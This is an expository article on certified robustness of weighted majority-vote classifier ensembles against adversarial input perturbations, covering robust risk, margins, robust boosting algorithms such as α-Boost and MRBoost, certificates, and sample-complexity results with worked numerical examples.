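# Certified robustness of majority-vote ensembles to adversarial input perturbations

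## Voting classifiers, worst-case perturbations and certificates

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "panda" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. A majority-vote ensemble combines several classifiers, called voters. Each voter has a weight, and the ensemble outputs the label with the most total weight. An adversary is someone who knows the ensemble and picks the most damaging change to the input from a stated set of small changes. The ensemble has certified robustness at an input when there is a proof that no change in the set alters its output.

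### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a neural network's prediction, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. The change has to be chosen for this purpose, since random noise of the same size would not normally have the same effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added that networks often give the wrong answer with high confidence, and attributed this to their largely linear response to inputs. The working definition has changed little since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as an input x̃ that the network gets wrong although its distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a correctly classified x is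 very small.

One of the 2013 findings was that adversarial examples made for one network also tended to fool other networks, including some with different settings and others trained on different data. This matters a good deal for voting because voters that fail on the same altered image cannot correct one another.

To prove anything, one has to fix which alterations count. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write U(x) for the perturbation set of x: all the versions of x that the adversary may submit. The usual choice is a ball of radius ε in some norm,

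U(x) = { z : ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε }.

The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the adversary may alter every pixel of an image a little. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes over all coordinates. Much experimental work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by up to eight steps. A perturbation set need not be a ball, and real attackers do not always stay within one, but exact computation usually needs a shape this simple.

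The ordinary risk of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a random example. Robust risk is stricter:

R(h) = E over random (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y] ].

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, and "sup" takes the largest value over the perturbation set U(x), so an example counts as an error if even one z in that set is misclassified. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, but 30 of those 90 have some allowed perturbation that changes the answer. Its ordinary error on the 100 photographs is 10% and its robust error is 40%. If U(x) contains only x, the two errors are equal.

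Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) learns a robust classifier by choosing, from some class, the one with the fewest worst-case errors on the training sample. Finding the exact worst perturbation of even one example is usually too hard. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem intractable for a weighted vote, whose output jumps from one label to another instead of changing smoothly. In practice people use an attack, an algorithm that searches for a harmful perturbation. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss (a smooth measure of its error). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps from a random start and moves the point back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves.

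For each batch of training examples, adversarial training runs an attack, replaces the examples with the perturbed versions the attack finds, and adjusts the network to classify those correctly. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) points out that this requires a hard search for every example in every pass, and usually a larger network than ordinary training needs. The method only approximates robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), because an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) can miss the worst perturbation of an image, and nothing in the training corrects for the miss.

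### The weighted vote and its margin

Let Q(h) be the weight of voter h, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted majority vote is

H(x) = the label j with the largest total of Q(h) over all voters h for which h(x) = j.

Its margin at x is the weight behind the correct label y minus the weight behind the strongest wrong label. A vote of 0.7 to 0.3 for the correct label has margin 0.4, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. The robust margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set:

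robust margin at (x, y) = min over z in U(x) of [ weight for y at z − largest weight for any wrong label at z ].

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, use the fact that a vote is correct at every allowed perturbation exactly when the smallest margin over those perturbations is positive (counting ties as failures). A large margin at the unperturbed input x does not guarantee this. Every voter can classify a clean photograph correctly, giving a margin of 1, yet misclassify it when pixel values change by two grey levels.

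### Boosting in brief

Boosting is the best-known way to build a weighted vote. It starts from a weak learner, a procedure that, however one weights the training examples, returns a voter slightly better than chance. Schapire, in *Boosting*, gives the figures of 55% accuracy for such a voter and 99% for the vote that boosting can make from many of them, given enough data. AdaBoost, which he and Yoav Freund introduced in 1995, works in rounds. In each round the weak learner returns a voter, and the algorithm measures the voter's weighted error, err. It then gives the voter the weight

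α = ½ ln( (1 − err) / err )

and multiplies the weight of every example by e^α if the voter got it wrong and by e^−α if the voter got it right. Finally it rescales the example weights so that they again add up to 1.

If ten examples each have weight 0.1 and the first voter gets three of them wrong, then err is 0.30 and α is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.42. The weight of each wrong example rises from 0.1 to 0.153, and the weight of each right one falls to 0.065. Dividing by the new total, 0.917, gives each wrong example a weight of 0.167 and each right one 0.071. The three mistakes now carry exactly half of the weight, so the first voter would do no better than chance on the new weights, and the weak learner has to return a different voter.

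In Schapire's example, the next two voters have errors of 0.21 and 0.14, and weights of 0.65 and 0.92. Any two of the three weights add up to more than the third, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted majority vote.

If every voter beats chance by at least γ, the vote's training error after T rounds is at most e^(−2γ²T). For voters with 55% accuracy, γ is 0.05, and with 1,000 training examples the bound guarantees no training errors after about 1,400 rounds. Margins keep growing after the training error reaches zero. In one run on a dataset of letters, the training error was zero after five rounds. Between round 5 and round 1,000, the smallest training margin rose from 0.14 to 0.55 and the test error fell from 8.4% to 3.1%.

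All of this concerns unperturbed inputs. AdaBoost raises the weight of an example x when a voter misclassifies it, regardless of how the voter classifies the neighbours of x. Abernethy and colleagues instead count a voter as wrong on x if it misclassifies any input in the perturbation set of x, and they require a robust weak learner that beats chance under this stricter definition.

### Three voters and three perturbations

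A very small example illustrates much of the theory. One input has the correct label y, and three of its allowed perturbations, a, b and c, can cause errors. Three voters have equal weight, and each errs on a different one of these perturbations.

| Perturbation | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | wrong | right | right | right |
| b | right | wrong | right | right |
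| c | right | right | wrong | right |

No voter is robust at this input, since the adversary can fool any one of them by choosing the right perturbation. But the adversary must submit the same perturbed input to all three voters, and two of them classify it correctly whichever perturbation it chooses. The majority vote is therefore robust, with a robust margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Now suppose all three voters err on a and are right on b and c. Each voter still has one harmful perturbation and would look equally robust if tested alone. The adversary submits a, the vote is unanimously wrong, and the robust margin is −1. The two cases differ in whether the voters' failures overlap, which measuring each voter separately cannot reveal.

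Zhang and colleagues use a continuous version of the same idea in a proof. Their only training point is x = 0 on a line, and the adversary may move it by up to 1 in either direction. Each voter is wrong on one interval of length 0.1 within that range and right everywhere else, so no single voter is robust. The ensemble has twenty such voters, whose intervals cover the range from −1 to 1 end to end. A perturbed point lies in one interval, or in two if it falls on a shared endpoint. At least eighteen voters are therefore right at every point in the range, and the robust margin is 0.8.

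The general fact behind these examples is that the worst case of an average never exceeds the average of the worst cases. For voters h₁, …, h_M with weights α₁, …, α_M,

max over z of Σ αᵢ · 1[hᵢ(z) ≠ y] ≤ Σ αᵢ · max over z of 1[hᵢ(z) ≠ y].

The inequality holds because, at the z that is worst for the average, each voter's error is at most that voter's own worst error. The right-hand side uses the worst perturbation for each voter separately, while the left-hand side uses the same perturbation for all of them. With separate failures, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is 1. With a shared failure, averaging gives no improvement, since both sides are 1.

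Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, analyze the left-hand side. A perturbation's effect depends only on which voters it fools, so an infinite ball reduces to at most 2^M cases per input. They also bound how much averaging can help. If the voters' robust risks, from smallest to largest, are η₁ to η_M, no choice of weights brings the worst-case average, taken over random examples, below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. Three voters that are never robust each have η = 1, so the bound is 1/3, and the voters in the table above reach it.

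Their quantity is the risk of a different classifier, one that draws a single voter at random for each input after the adversary has committed to a perturbation. That classifier can never do worse than its worst member, but a deterministic majority vote can. For example, suppose that three voters classify three inputs, and that voters 1 and 2 share a harmful perturbation on the first input, voters 2 and 3 on the second, and voters 1 and 3 on the third. Each voter fails on two of the three inputs, but the vote fails on all three. Dbouk and Shanbhag make the same point about ensembles that average their members' numerical scores.

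The vote's robust risk still has a weaker bound, twice the weighted average of its members' robust risks, because a vote can only be wrong at a point where the wrong voters hold at least half of the weight. Viallard and colleagues prove inequalities with the same factor of two for related risks. If the members each fail on 10% of examples, the vote fails on at most 20%. If they each fail on half or more, the bound is at least 100% and so uninformative, and it could not have shown that the vote in the table is robust.

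*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if the voters' failures on a given perturbed input are independent, the chance that the majority fails falls exponentially as voters are added. If each voter has a 20% chance of failure, a majority fails about 10% of the time with three voters and about 1% with eleven. But this applies to a given perturbed input, and an adversary who knows the whole ensemble will look for a perturbation on which the failures coincide. Independence is also a strong assumption for networks that share adversarial examples. Abernethy and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining models blindly did not improve robustness, so they change the training instead of simply adding voters.

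### What different kinds of evidence establish

Claims that an ensemble is robust rest on different kinds of support. One kind is a learning theorem, which describes a training procedure. In the version that Montasser and colleagues use, a procedure succeeds if, for every data distribution, training on a large enough random sample produces, with high probability, a classifier whose robust risk is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest in some reference class. The required sample size must not depend on the distribution. This is a strong guarantee about average robustness on future examples from the same source as the training data, but it does not identify which inputs are safe.

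A statistical bound gives a ceiling on the risk of one trained classifier that holds with, say, 95% confidence. The ceiling is the error measured on a finite sample plus an allowance for chance and for the flexibility of the learner. The allowance matters here because, as Montasser and colleagues note, robust error can grow much more between training data and new data than ordinary error does. The ceiling may also apply to a different risk from the true robust risk. Viallard and colleagues, for example, bound the chance that some perturbation in a random handful fools the vote, which is never larger than the true robust risk and may be much smaller.

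A certificate applies to a single input and involves no probability over future data. For a weighted vote, *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) requires that the winning label provably stay the same throughout the ε-ball around the input. That label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. An input without a certificate may still be robust, because many verification methods rely on over-approximation. They check a larger and simpler set of outcomes than the perturbations can produce, so they fail to certify some robust inputs.

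*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) combines a certified radius with a statistical bound for votes that use randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by the most frequent answer over noisy copies of it.

An attack such as PGD can prove that a classifier is not robust at an input by finding a harmful perturbation, but its failure to find one does not prove robustness, because it can miss perturbations that exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) considers a hypothetical perfect attack oracle, which returns a harmful perturbation whenever there is one. If this oracle finds none, the classifier is certified robust at that input, and the thesis uses this fact to certify a weighted majority vote.

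Suppose a vote labels 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 330 of those, and a verifier certifies 300 of the remaining 520. The robust accuracy on these images is then between 30% and 52%. A better verifier can raise the lower figure, and a better attack can lower the upper one, sometimes by a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with GAIR, a variant of adversarial training that gives examples unequal weights. Its accuracy was 59.0% under PGD with 20 steps, and almost the same with 100 steps. It was 44.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, at the same radius of 8/255.

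## How boosting reweights perturbed examples, and when it provably works

AdaBoost needs only that, for every weighting of the training examples, some voter beats chance. Extending it to robust votes requires defining "beating chance" when an adversary can alter each example, and choosing whether to weight whole examples or their individual perturbed versions. Weighting whole examples is simpler, but it rules out some sets of voters whose majority vote would be perfectly robust.

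### The robust boosting theorem

With more than two labels, 50% accuracy is no longer a natural benchmark, so Abernethy and colleagues score a voter h against one wrong label at a time. For an example x with correct label y and a wrong label y′, their robust loss is

ℓ(h; x, y, y′) = 1[h(z) = y′ for some z in U(x)] − 1[h(z) = y for all z in U(x)].

The loss is −1 if the voter is right on the whole perturbation set, +1 if some perturbation makes it answer y′, and 0 if perturbations can cause only wrong answers other than y′. Suppose the correct label is "cat", and perturbations can change a voter's answer to "dog" but never to "fox". Its loss is then +1 when y′ is "dog" and 0 when y′ is "fox". A voter that ignores its input and always gives the same randomly chosen label has an expected loss of 0, so 0 is also the chance level.

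A (γ, δ)-robust weak learner is a procedure that, for any weighting of the pairs (training example, wrong label), returns a voter with an average loss of at most −γ. Here δ is the radius of the ball U(x). By the theorem, if such a learner exists for some γ > 0, then some voter weights Q make the weighted vote correct on every perturbation of every training example.

The proof turns this into an ordinary boosting problem. It gives each voter h a companion h̃ that maps each training point x to a set of labels. The set h̃(x) contains the correct label y if h is right on all of U(x), and it contains a wrong label y′ if some perturbation in U(x) makes h output y′. The ordinary multiclass loss of h̃, 𝟙[y′ ∈ h̃(x)] − 𝟙[y ∈ h̃(x)], then equals the robust loss of h. A robust weak learner for the voters is therefore an ordinary weak learner for their companions, so the older theory of multiclass boosting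 applies.

That theory rests on the minimax theorem of game theory. In the relevant game, one player chooses a pair of an example and a wrong label, the other chooses a voter, and the second player pays the loss. The weak-learning assumption means that for any mixture of pairs the first player might announce, the second has a reply with an average loss of at most −γ. By the minimax theorem, the second player can do equally well by moving first and announcing a mixture Q of voters. This one mixture then has an average loss of at most −γ against every pair, so for every training example and every wrong label y′,

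(weight of voters right on all of U(x)) − (weight of voters that some perturbation turns to y′) ≥ γ.

At every z in U(x), the correct label has at least the first weight and y′ has at most the second. The correct label therefore leads by at least γ throughout U(x), so the robust margin is at least γ on every training example.

A boosting algorithm constructs Q, moving weight in each round towards the pairs with high loss. The guarantee covers only the training examples. Abernethy and colleagues give no bound for new data because they consider existing bounds far too loose for deep networks, even without an adversary.

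### A cheaper condition that asks for more

Checking the robust loss takes a lot of computation because each wrong label needs its own search for a perturbation. ImageNet, a collection of photographs commonly used with 1,000 classes, would need 999 searches per image. Abernethy and colleagues therefore also define a one-vs-all loss, which is +1 if any perturbation makes the voter wrong in any way and −1 otherwise. This loss needs only one search per example, and boosting now assigns weights to examples alone. If the weighted average loss is at most −γ, the voter is right under every allowed perturbation for examples that carry at least (1 + γ)/2 of the weight.

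The one-vs-all loss is never smaller than the original loss, so a learner that satisfies the new condition also satisfies the old one. The reverse is false when there are many labels. A counterexample has five voters and five training examples, arranged in a cycle so that each voter is robust on two examples and each example has two robust voters. On each example, the adversary can make the other three voters predict three different wrong labels. If the voters have equal weight, the correct label always has at least 0.4 of the vote and no wrong label has more than 0.2, so the original condition holds with γ = 0.2. But if the examples have equal weight, each voter is robust on only 40% of the total example weight, so the one-vs-all condition fails.

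Under the stricter condition, the correct label gets at least (1 + γ)/2 of the vote at every perturbation, which is an outright majority. In the cycle of five, which does not meet this condition, it may get only 40%.

Even a single exact search is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Abernethy and colleagues show that an approximate checker is good enough if one accepts a smaller radius. The checker may return any harmful perturbation of size up to δ, but it must return one whenever one of size up to δ/c exists, for some fixed c. If the class of voters is rich enough at radius δ, boosting with this checker gives a vote that is robust on the training set at radius δ/c. Earlier work had built efficient checkers for polynomial threshold functions and some two-layer networks.

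Their method for larger neural networks replaces the one-vs-all loss with the cross-entropy loss, a smooth function of the network's scores, evaluated at the worst perturbation. If this loss is below ln 2 on an example, the classifier is right on the whole perturbation set. The method adds networks one at a time and trains each new one to reduce the loss of the combined scores. Running every earlier network on every perturbed image would be slow, so the training procedure perturbs only the new network's input and reuses the earlier networks' scores on the clean image. A real adversary would perturb the input to all of them, so the theorem no longer applies and the support for this version is experimental.

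### α-Boost and the number of rounds

The α-Boost algorithm, from Schapire and Freund's 2012 textbook on boosting, gives a simple answer to how many voters a robust vote needs. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) state it for the robust loss in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*. The algorithm gives each of the m training examples a weight of 1/m and then repeats two steps.

1. Draw a sample according to the current weights and call the weak robust learner on it. Repeat until it returns a voter whose worst-case error under those weights is at most 1/3.
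2. Multiply the weight of each example x by e^(−2α) if the voter is right on all of U(x), and by 1 otherwise. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The output is an unweighted majority vote. Unlike in AdaBoost, α is the same in every round. Blum and colleagues set it to 1/8, so an example loses about 22% of its weight, before rescaling, whenever a voter is robust on it.

The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of m, because the total weight shrinks faster than the weight of any example on which at most half of the voters are robust. Without rescaling, examples holding at least two thirds of the total weight lose 22% of their weight in each round, so the total falls to at most 85.3% of its previous value. If at most half of the voters from the whole run are robust on a particular example, that example keeps at least 88.2% of its weight per round on average.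 Its share of the total starts at 1/m and grows by at least 3.5% per round on average, so it would exceed 100% after about 29 ln m rounds. Since that is impossible, more than half of the voters must be robust on every example after that many rounds, and the majority vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of the training set.

Blum and colleagues use a slightly looser bound from the textbook. After T rounds, the share of voters that are robust on any given example is at least

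2/3 − (2/3)α − ln(m) / (2αT),

which exceeds 1/2 when α = 1/8 and T = 1 + 48 ln m. That comes to 333 rounds for 1,000 examples and 665 for a million, so a thousand times as much data needs only about twice as many voters.

α-Boost remains part of the newest theory. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaces boosting with bagging, which trains the voters independently on random resamples of the data, for the case in which some classifier in the class has no robust error. Bagging can train all its voters in parallel, whereas boosting has to wait for each voter before it can reweight. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, Montasser still uses α-Boost, with small bagged votes as its voters, on the largest part of the sample that a single classifier can fit robustly. The result is a majority vote of majority votes.

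### When no voter is robust on its own

In the earlier example, a single input has perturbations a, b and c, and each of three voters errs on a different one, yet their majority vote is robust. All the weight must go on that one input, where every voter has a worst-case error of 1, so the one-vs-all condition fails. The original condition also fails, because its loss can be negative only if a voter is correct on the whole perturbation set.

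The same problem can arise on any training set. If all the weight is on one example, both conditions require a single voter to be robust on that example. This is hard to achieve with small voters, and it is unnecessary because the majority vote can be robust on an example even if no single voter is.

The solution is to weight each pair of an example and a perturbation. If the weights on a, b and c sum to 1, the smallest is at most 1/3, so the voter that errs only on that perturbation has a weighted error of at most 1/3. This is well below one half, so ordinary boosting works. The table shows AdaBoost running on the three pairs.

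| Round | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c | Voter returned | Weighted error | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Voter 1 | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Voter 2 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Voter 3 | 1/6 | 0.80 |

After three rounds, any two voters together outweigh the third, and the vote is robust.

Montasser and colleagues use this idea to prove that a robust vote exists for a very broad range of classes, provided that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Their weak learner draws a modest number of pairs according to the current weights, traces each back to the training example it came from, and runs RERM on those original examples. The resulting voter is right on every perturbation of them, and so on every pair drawn. Ordinary, non-robust learning theory, applied to the perturbed points, then implies that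 for some such draw the voter errs on less than a third of the total weight. The number of pairs needed is proportional to the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

A perturbation set may contain infinitely many points, so α-Boost could have infinitely many weights to update. Montasser and colleagues avoid this by noting that RERM can return only finitely many different voters, one for each small subset of the training sample. Two perturbed points that fool the same voters are interchangeable, so the algorithm keeps one point of each kind. α-Boost then runs on a finite list, for a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of its length, and the correct label of every perturbed example gets at least 5/9 of the votes. The list can be enormous, so this is mainly a proof that robust learning is possible. *Adversarially Robust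 Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) also runs α-Boost on a finite list of perturbed examples, but gets its voters from a different subroutine. It likewise obtains a majority vote with no worst-case errors on the training sample.

### Margin boosting as a game

Zhang and colleagues turn weights on perturbed points into a boosting method called MRBoost. It looks for the voter weights Q that make the smallest robust margin on the training set as large as possible:

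maximise over Q the minimum, over all (x, y), wrong labels y′ and z in U(x), of [ weight for y at z − weight for y′ at z ].

This is again a two-player game, but the adversary now chooses the perturbation along with the example and the wrong label. All voters therefore receive the same z, as they would in a real attack.

The matching weak-learning condition requires a fixed τ > 0 such that, for any weighting of the triples of example, wrong label and perturbation, some voter outputs the correct label more often than the triple's wrong label by at least τ. With two labels, this means an accuracy of at least (1 + τ)/2 on the weighted perturbed points. Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a vote that is fully robust on the training set. It is necessary because, if a vote has a robust margin of at least τ on every training example, its voters' average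 lead under any weighting is at least τ, and at least one voter must do as well as the average. Sufficiency follows from the minimax theorem if the set of voters and the perturbation set satisfy a compactness condition.

| Condition | What the weights are on | What some voter has to achieve | Three-voter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all (Abernethy and colleagues) | Examples | Right on whole perturbation sets with more than half of the weight | Fails |
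| Multiclass (Abernethy and colleagues) | Examples with a wrong label | Right on the whole set more often than some perturbation turns it to that label | Fails |
| Margin boosting (Zhang and colleagues) | Examples with a wrong label and a perturbation | Right at that perturbation more often than it gives that label | Holds, with τ = 1/3 |

Each condition in the table implies the one below it. The last implication holds because a voter that is right on the whole set is right at the chosen perturbation, and if a voter gives y′ at that perturbation, the adversary can turn it to y′. Zhang and colleagues show that the converse fails, using their example of voters that each err on one short interval of a line. No voter in that example is robust, but for any weighting of the perturbed points, some voter is right on at least 90% of the weight.

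They call their framework optimal because no boosting method can guarantee full robust accuracy on the training set under a weaker condition. This is true almost by definition, since the condition holds exactly when a robust vote exists. This optimality does not make the required voters easier to find, and finding them takes most of the computation.

In its exact form, MRBoost starts with equal weight on every combination. Each round adds the voter with the lowest weighted loss, where a voter scores −1 for giving the correct label, +1 for giving y′ and 0 for anything else. The new weight of a combination is proportional to

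exp( η × the sum of its losses over all voters so far ),

where η is a small step size. Perturbations that fool many of the existing voters gain weight, and the others keep a little. The final classifier gives every voter an equal say. With no perturbations and two labels, this is AdaBoost except for the choice of η. Zhang and colleagues stress that spreading the weight over many perturbations, instead of putting it all on the current worst one, is important for convergence.

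They also prove that after T rounds, the smallest robust margin on the training set falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√T but grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would take nearly a billion rounds, even ignoring the bound's constants and logarithms. Their experiments use five rounds. For images, the theorem therefore shows that the method eventually converges, but it gives no useful guarantee for ensembles of practical size.

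The version for neural networks also changes the algorithm. Sampling from the exact weights takes too much computation, so it picks training images at random and uses PGD to attack the current ensemble, including the network in training, and find one bad perturbation of each image. It trains that network on the perturbed images with a loss that raises the score of the correct label and lowers the scores of wrong ones. Unlike the method of Abernethy and colleagues, it applies the perturbation to every network, which is closer to what an attacker does. But it puts all of an image's weight on the single perturbation that PGD finds.

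### Learners that are robust on only a few inputs

Blum and colleagues study a much weaker learner, whose classifiers make few ordinary mistakes but are robust on only a fraction β of the data, such as 10%. In 2022, when they wrote, the best robust accuracy on a public leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks was about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. α-Boost already works if β is above one half, but below that, the voters that are not robust on an input can outvote the robust ones.

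Instead of voting, Blum and colleagues use each classifier only where it can be trusted. A classifier receives only the perturbed input z, not the original x, so for each classifier h they build a selective classifier that checks h on U⁻¹(z), the set of all inputs from which the adversary could have produced z. If h gives every input in this set the same label, the selective classifier outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains. Because x is always in U⁻¹(z), any label the selective classifier outputs is h(x), and the most the adversary can do is make it abstain.

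For this to be useful, the selective classifier must not abstain too often. It answers on every perturbation of x if h gives the same label to every input that shares a perturbation with x, so robustness is required on this larger set. If U(x) is a ball of radius r, the larger set is the ball of radius 2r, because two points up to 2r apart share the perturbation halfway between them.

Blum and colleagues give a counterexample showing that robustness on U(x) alone is not enough. It has infinitely many pairs of points, one labelled + and the other −, and the two points in each pair share one perturbed point z. Only one point of each pair ever occurs in the data, and z should have the label of that point. A learner can label all the original points correctly and label each z at random. It then makes no ordinary errors and is robust on half of the data on average, so β = 1/2. But the data can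 be spread over far more pairs than any sample contains, and a learner cannot tell which label z should have in an unseen pair. A majority vote over many such classifiers would therefore still label that z at random. Requiring robustness on the larger set excludes this learner, because that set contains both points of a pair and the learner gives them different labels.

The boosting algorithm, β-RoBoost, calls the learner on a sample of the data. It then discards the examples that the resulting selective classifier handles at every perturbation, calls the learner again on fresh examples from what remains, and repeats this for T rounds. Each round removes at least a fraction β of the remaining data, so at most a fraction (1 − β)^T is left at the end. The final predictor is a cascade that tries the selective classifiers in order and outputs the label from the first one that does not abstain.

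To reach a target robust risk ρ, the algorithm needs ln(2/ρ)/β calls to the learner. With β = 10% and ρ = 10%, that is 30 calls, after which at most 4.2% of the data is left over. The learner must also keep its ordinary error below βρ/2, which is 0.5% here, in every round. This requirement is hard to meet because the later rounds consist of exactly the examples on which no earlier classifier was robust. Blum and colleagues relax it by combining the two algorithms. β-RoBoost only has to reach a robust risk of 1/3, and α-Boost then takes a majority vote of many such cascades. The learner then has to keep its ordinary error below β/6, or 1.7% here, however low the final target is.

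They also prove a converse. With two labels, any learner with robust risk ρ < 1/4 on U(x) can be converted into one that is robust on the larger set for a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the data, with ordinary error at most 2ρ. The conversion picks the label that the classifier robustly predicts more often, and assigns it to every input that shares a perturbation with a point where the classifier robustly predicts that label. The requirement for the larger set is therefore no stronger than necessary. Both results assume that the true labelling rule has zero robust error.

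Blum and colleagues suggest training a cascade of neural networks to be robust at radius 2r, with each network after the first trained only on the examples where no earlier network was robust. Running the cascade would require checking whether a network gives the same label throughout a ball around each input, which is itself a certification problem. They leave open whether adversarial training would keep making progress on the harder examples that remain after each round.

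## How much data a robust vote needs

A vote that α-Boost has made robust on every training example may still fail on new ones. The amount of data needed to prevent this depends on the class of classifiers the voters come from, particularly its VC dimension d. Rules of the form "positive above some threshold" on a line have d = 1 because they can label any one point either way, but cannot label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative.

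Without an adversary, a learner can pick any classifier in the class that makes no training errors. The number of examples it needs for an error of ρ grows roughly like d/ρ. The robust counterpart of this learner is RERM. Both learners are proper, meaning they output a single member of the class. A majority vote of several members is usually improper, because it need not belong to the class. Below, n is the number of training examples, ρ is the target robust risk, and δ is the allowed probability of drawing a training sample for which the guarantee fails.

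### A class that no proper learner can learn

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that for some classes with d = 1, every proper learner fails however much data it has, even though each class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

The smallest case of the construction has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which lie far apart and all have the label +. The class has three classifiers. Classifier hᵢ labels everything + except one point zᵢ, an allowed perturbation of xᵢ. The data consist of two of the three inputs, in equal shares, and the learner does not know which two. If it sees one training example, x₁, it can rule out h₁, but h₂ and h₃ look equally good. One of them is perfectly robust on the data and the other fails on half of it, so guessing between h₂ and h₃ gives an expected robust risk of 1/4.

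A second or third example would probably be enough to identify the robust classifier here, so the general construction uses more inputs as the sample grows. For n training examples, it uses 3n inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, and one classifier for every choice of n of these inputs. Each classifier labels one perturbation of each of its n chosen inputs − and everything else +, and no two classifiers share a − point. The data are uniform over 2n of the inputs, so the classifier whose − points are all perturbations of the other n inputs is perfectly robust.

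The learner sees at most n of the 2n inputs that occur. Any classifier it outputs has n weak inputs. The learner can choose a classifier whose weak inputs are not among those it has seen, but half of the remaining candidates also occur in the data, and the sample does not identify which ones. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4, and with probability at least 1/7 the risk is above 1/8. Montasser and colleagues extend this result to every sample size with a single class by joining the constructions for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and making each group of classifiers wrong on the other groups' inputs.

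The VC dimension d is still 1. Two points in the same signature always get the same label, and no classifier labels two points from different signatures both −, so no pair of points gets all four labelings. The sets of inputs on which the classifiers are robust vary enormously across the class, but d measures only the variation in ordinary labels, which is small.

Each point belongs to at most one signature, so at most one classifier built for a given n is wrong there. The majority vote of any three of these classifiers is therefore right everywhere, as in the earlier example of three voters and three perturbations.

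The construction needs perturbation sets with more and more points as n grows. If no input has more than k perturbations, a single RERM does learn, from about d log(k)/ρ examples. Montasser credits this result to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. It applies to digital images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to eight steps either way, k is at most 17³⁰⁷², whose natural logarithm is about 8,700. Proper learning is then possible in principle, but the bound on the number of examples is thousands of times larger than for ordinary learning. Some dependence on log k is unavoidable, since Montasser and colleagues show that proper learners sometimes need at least log k examples whatever the VC dimension.

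### Boosting and compression

The same 2019 work proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. When some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the learner is the method described earlier, which runs α-Boost on a finite list of perturbed training points. Its candidate voters are the outputs of RERM on every subsample whose size is a fixed number proportional to d, so there are about n^d of them.

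Boosting gives the correct label at least 5/9 of the votes at every point on the list. The last step keeps a random subset of the voters. This subset is small enough to describe briefly but large enough that the correct label's share of the votes falls by less than 1/18 at every point, so the correct label still has more than half of the votes everywhere on the list.

The size of this selection is proportional to the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers such that, for every division of the set into two groups, some input makes the first group answer + and the second −. A class with a large d* has many patterns of agreement among its voters, so representing them all accurately requires a larger random selection.

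The remaining task is to show that a vote with no worst-case errors on the training sample does well on new data. Montasser and colleagues use sample compression. Each voter is the output of RERM on about d examples, so a list of k training examples, with k proportional to d × d*, is enough to rebuild the entire vote. Fix one such list and suppose that the vote it produces has a robust risk above ρ. The chance that this vote nevertheless makes no robust error on the other n − k examples is at most (1 − ρ)^(n−k). There are at most n^k possible lists, so adding up their chances shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

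robust risk ≤ ( k ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − k).

This is an old argument from ordinary learning. It also applies here because the robust loss of an example, like the ordinary loss, is either 0 or 1, and the examples outside the list were not used to build that vote.

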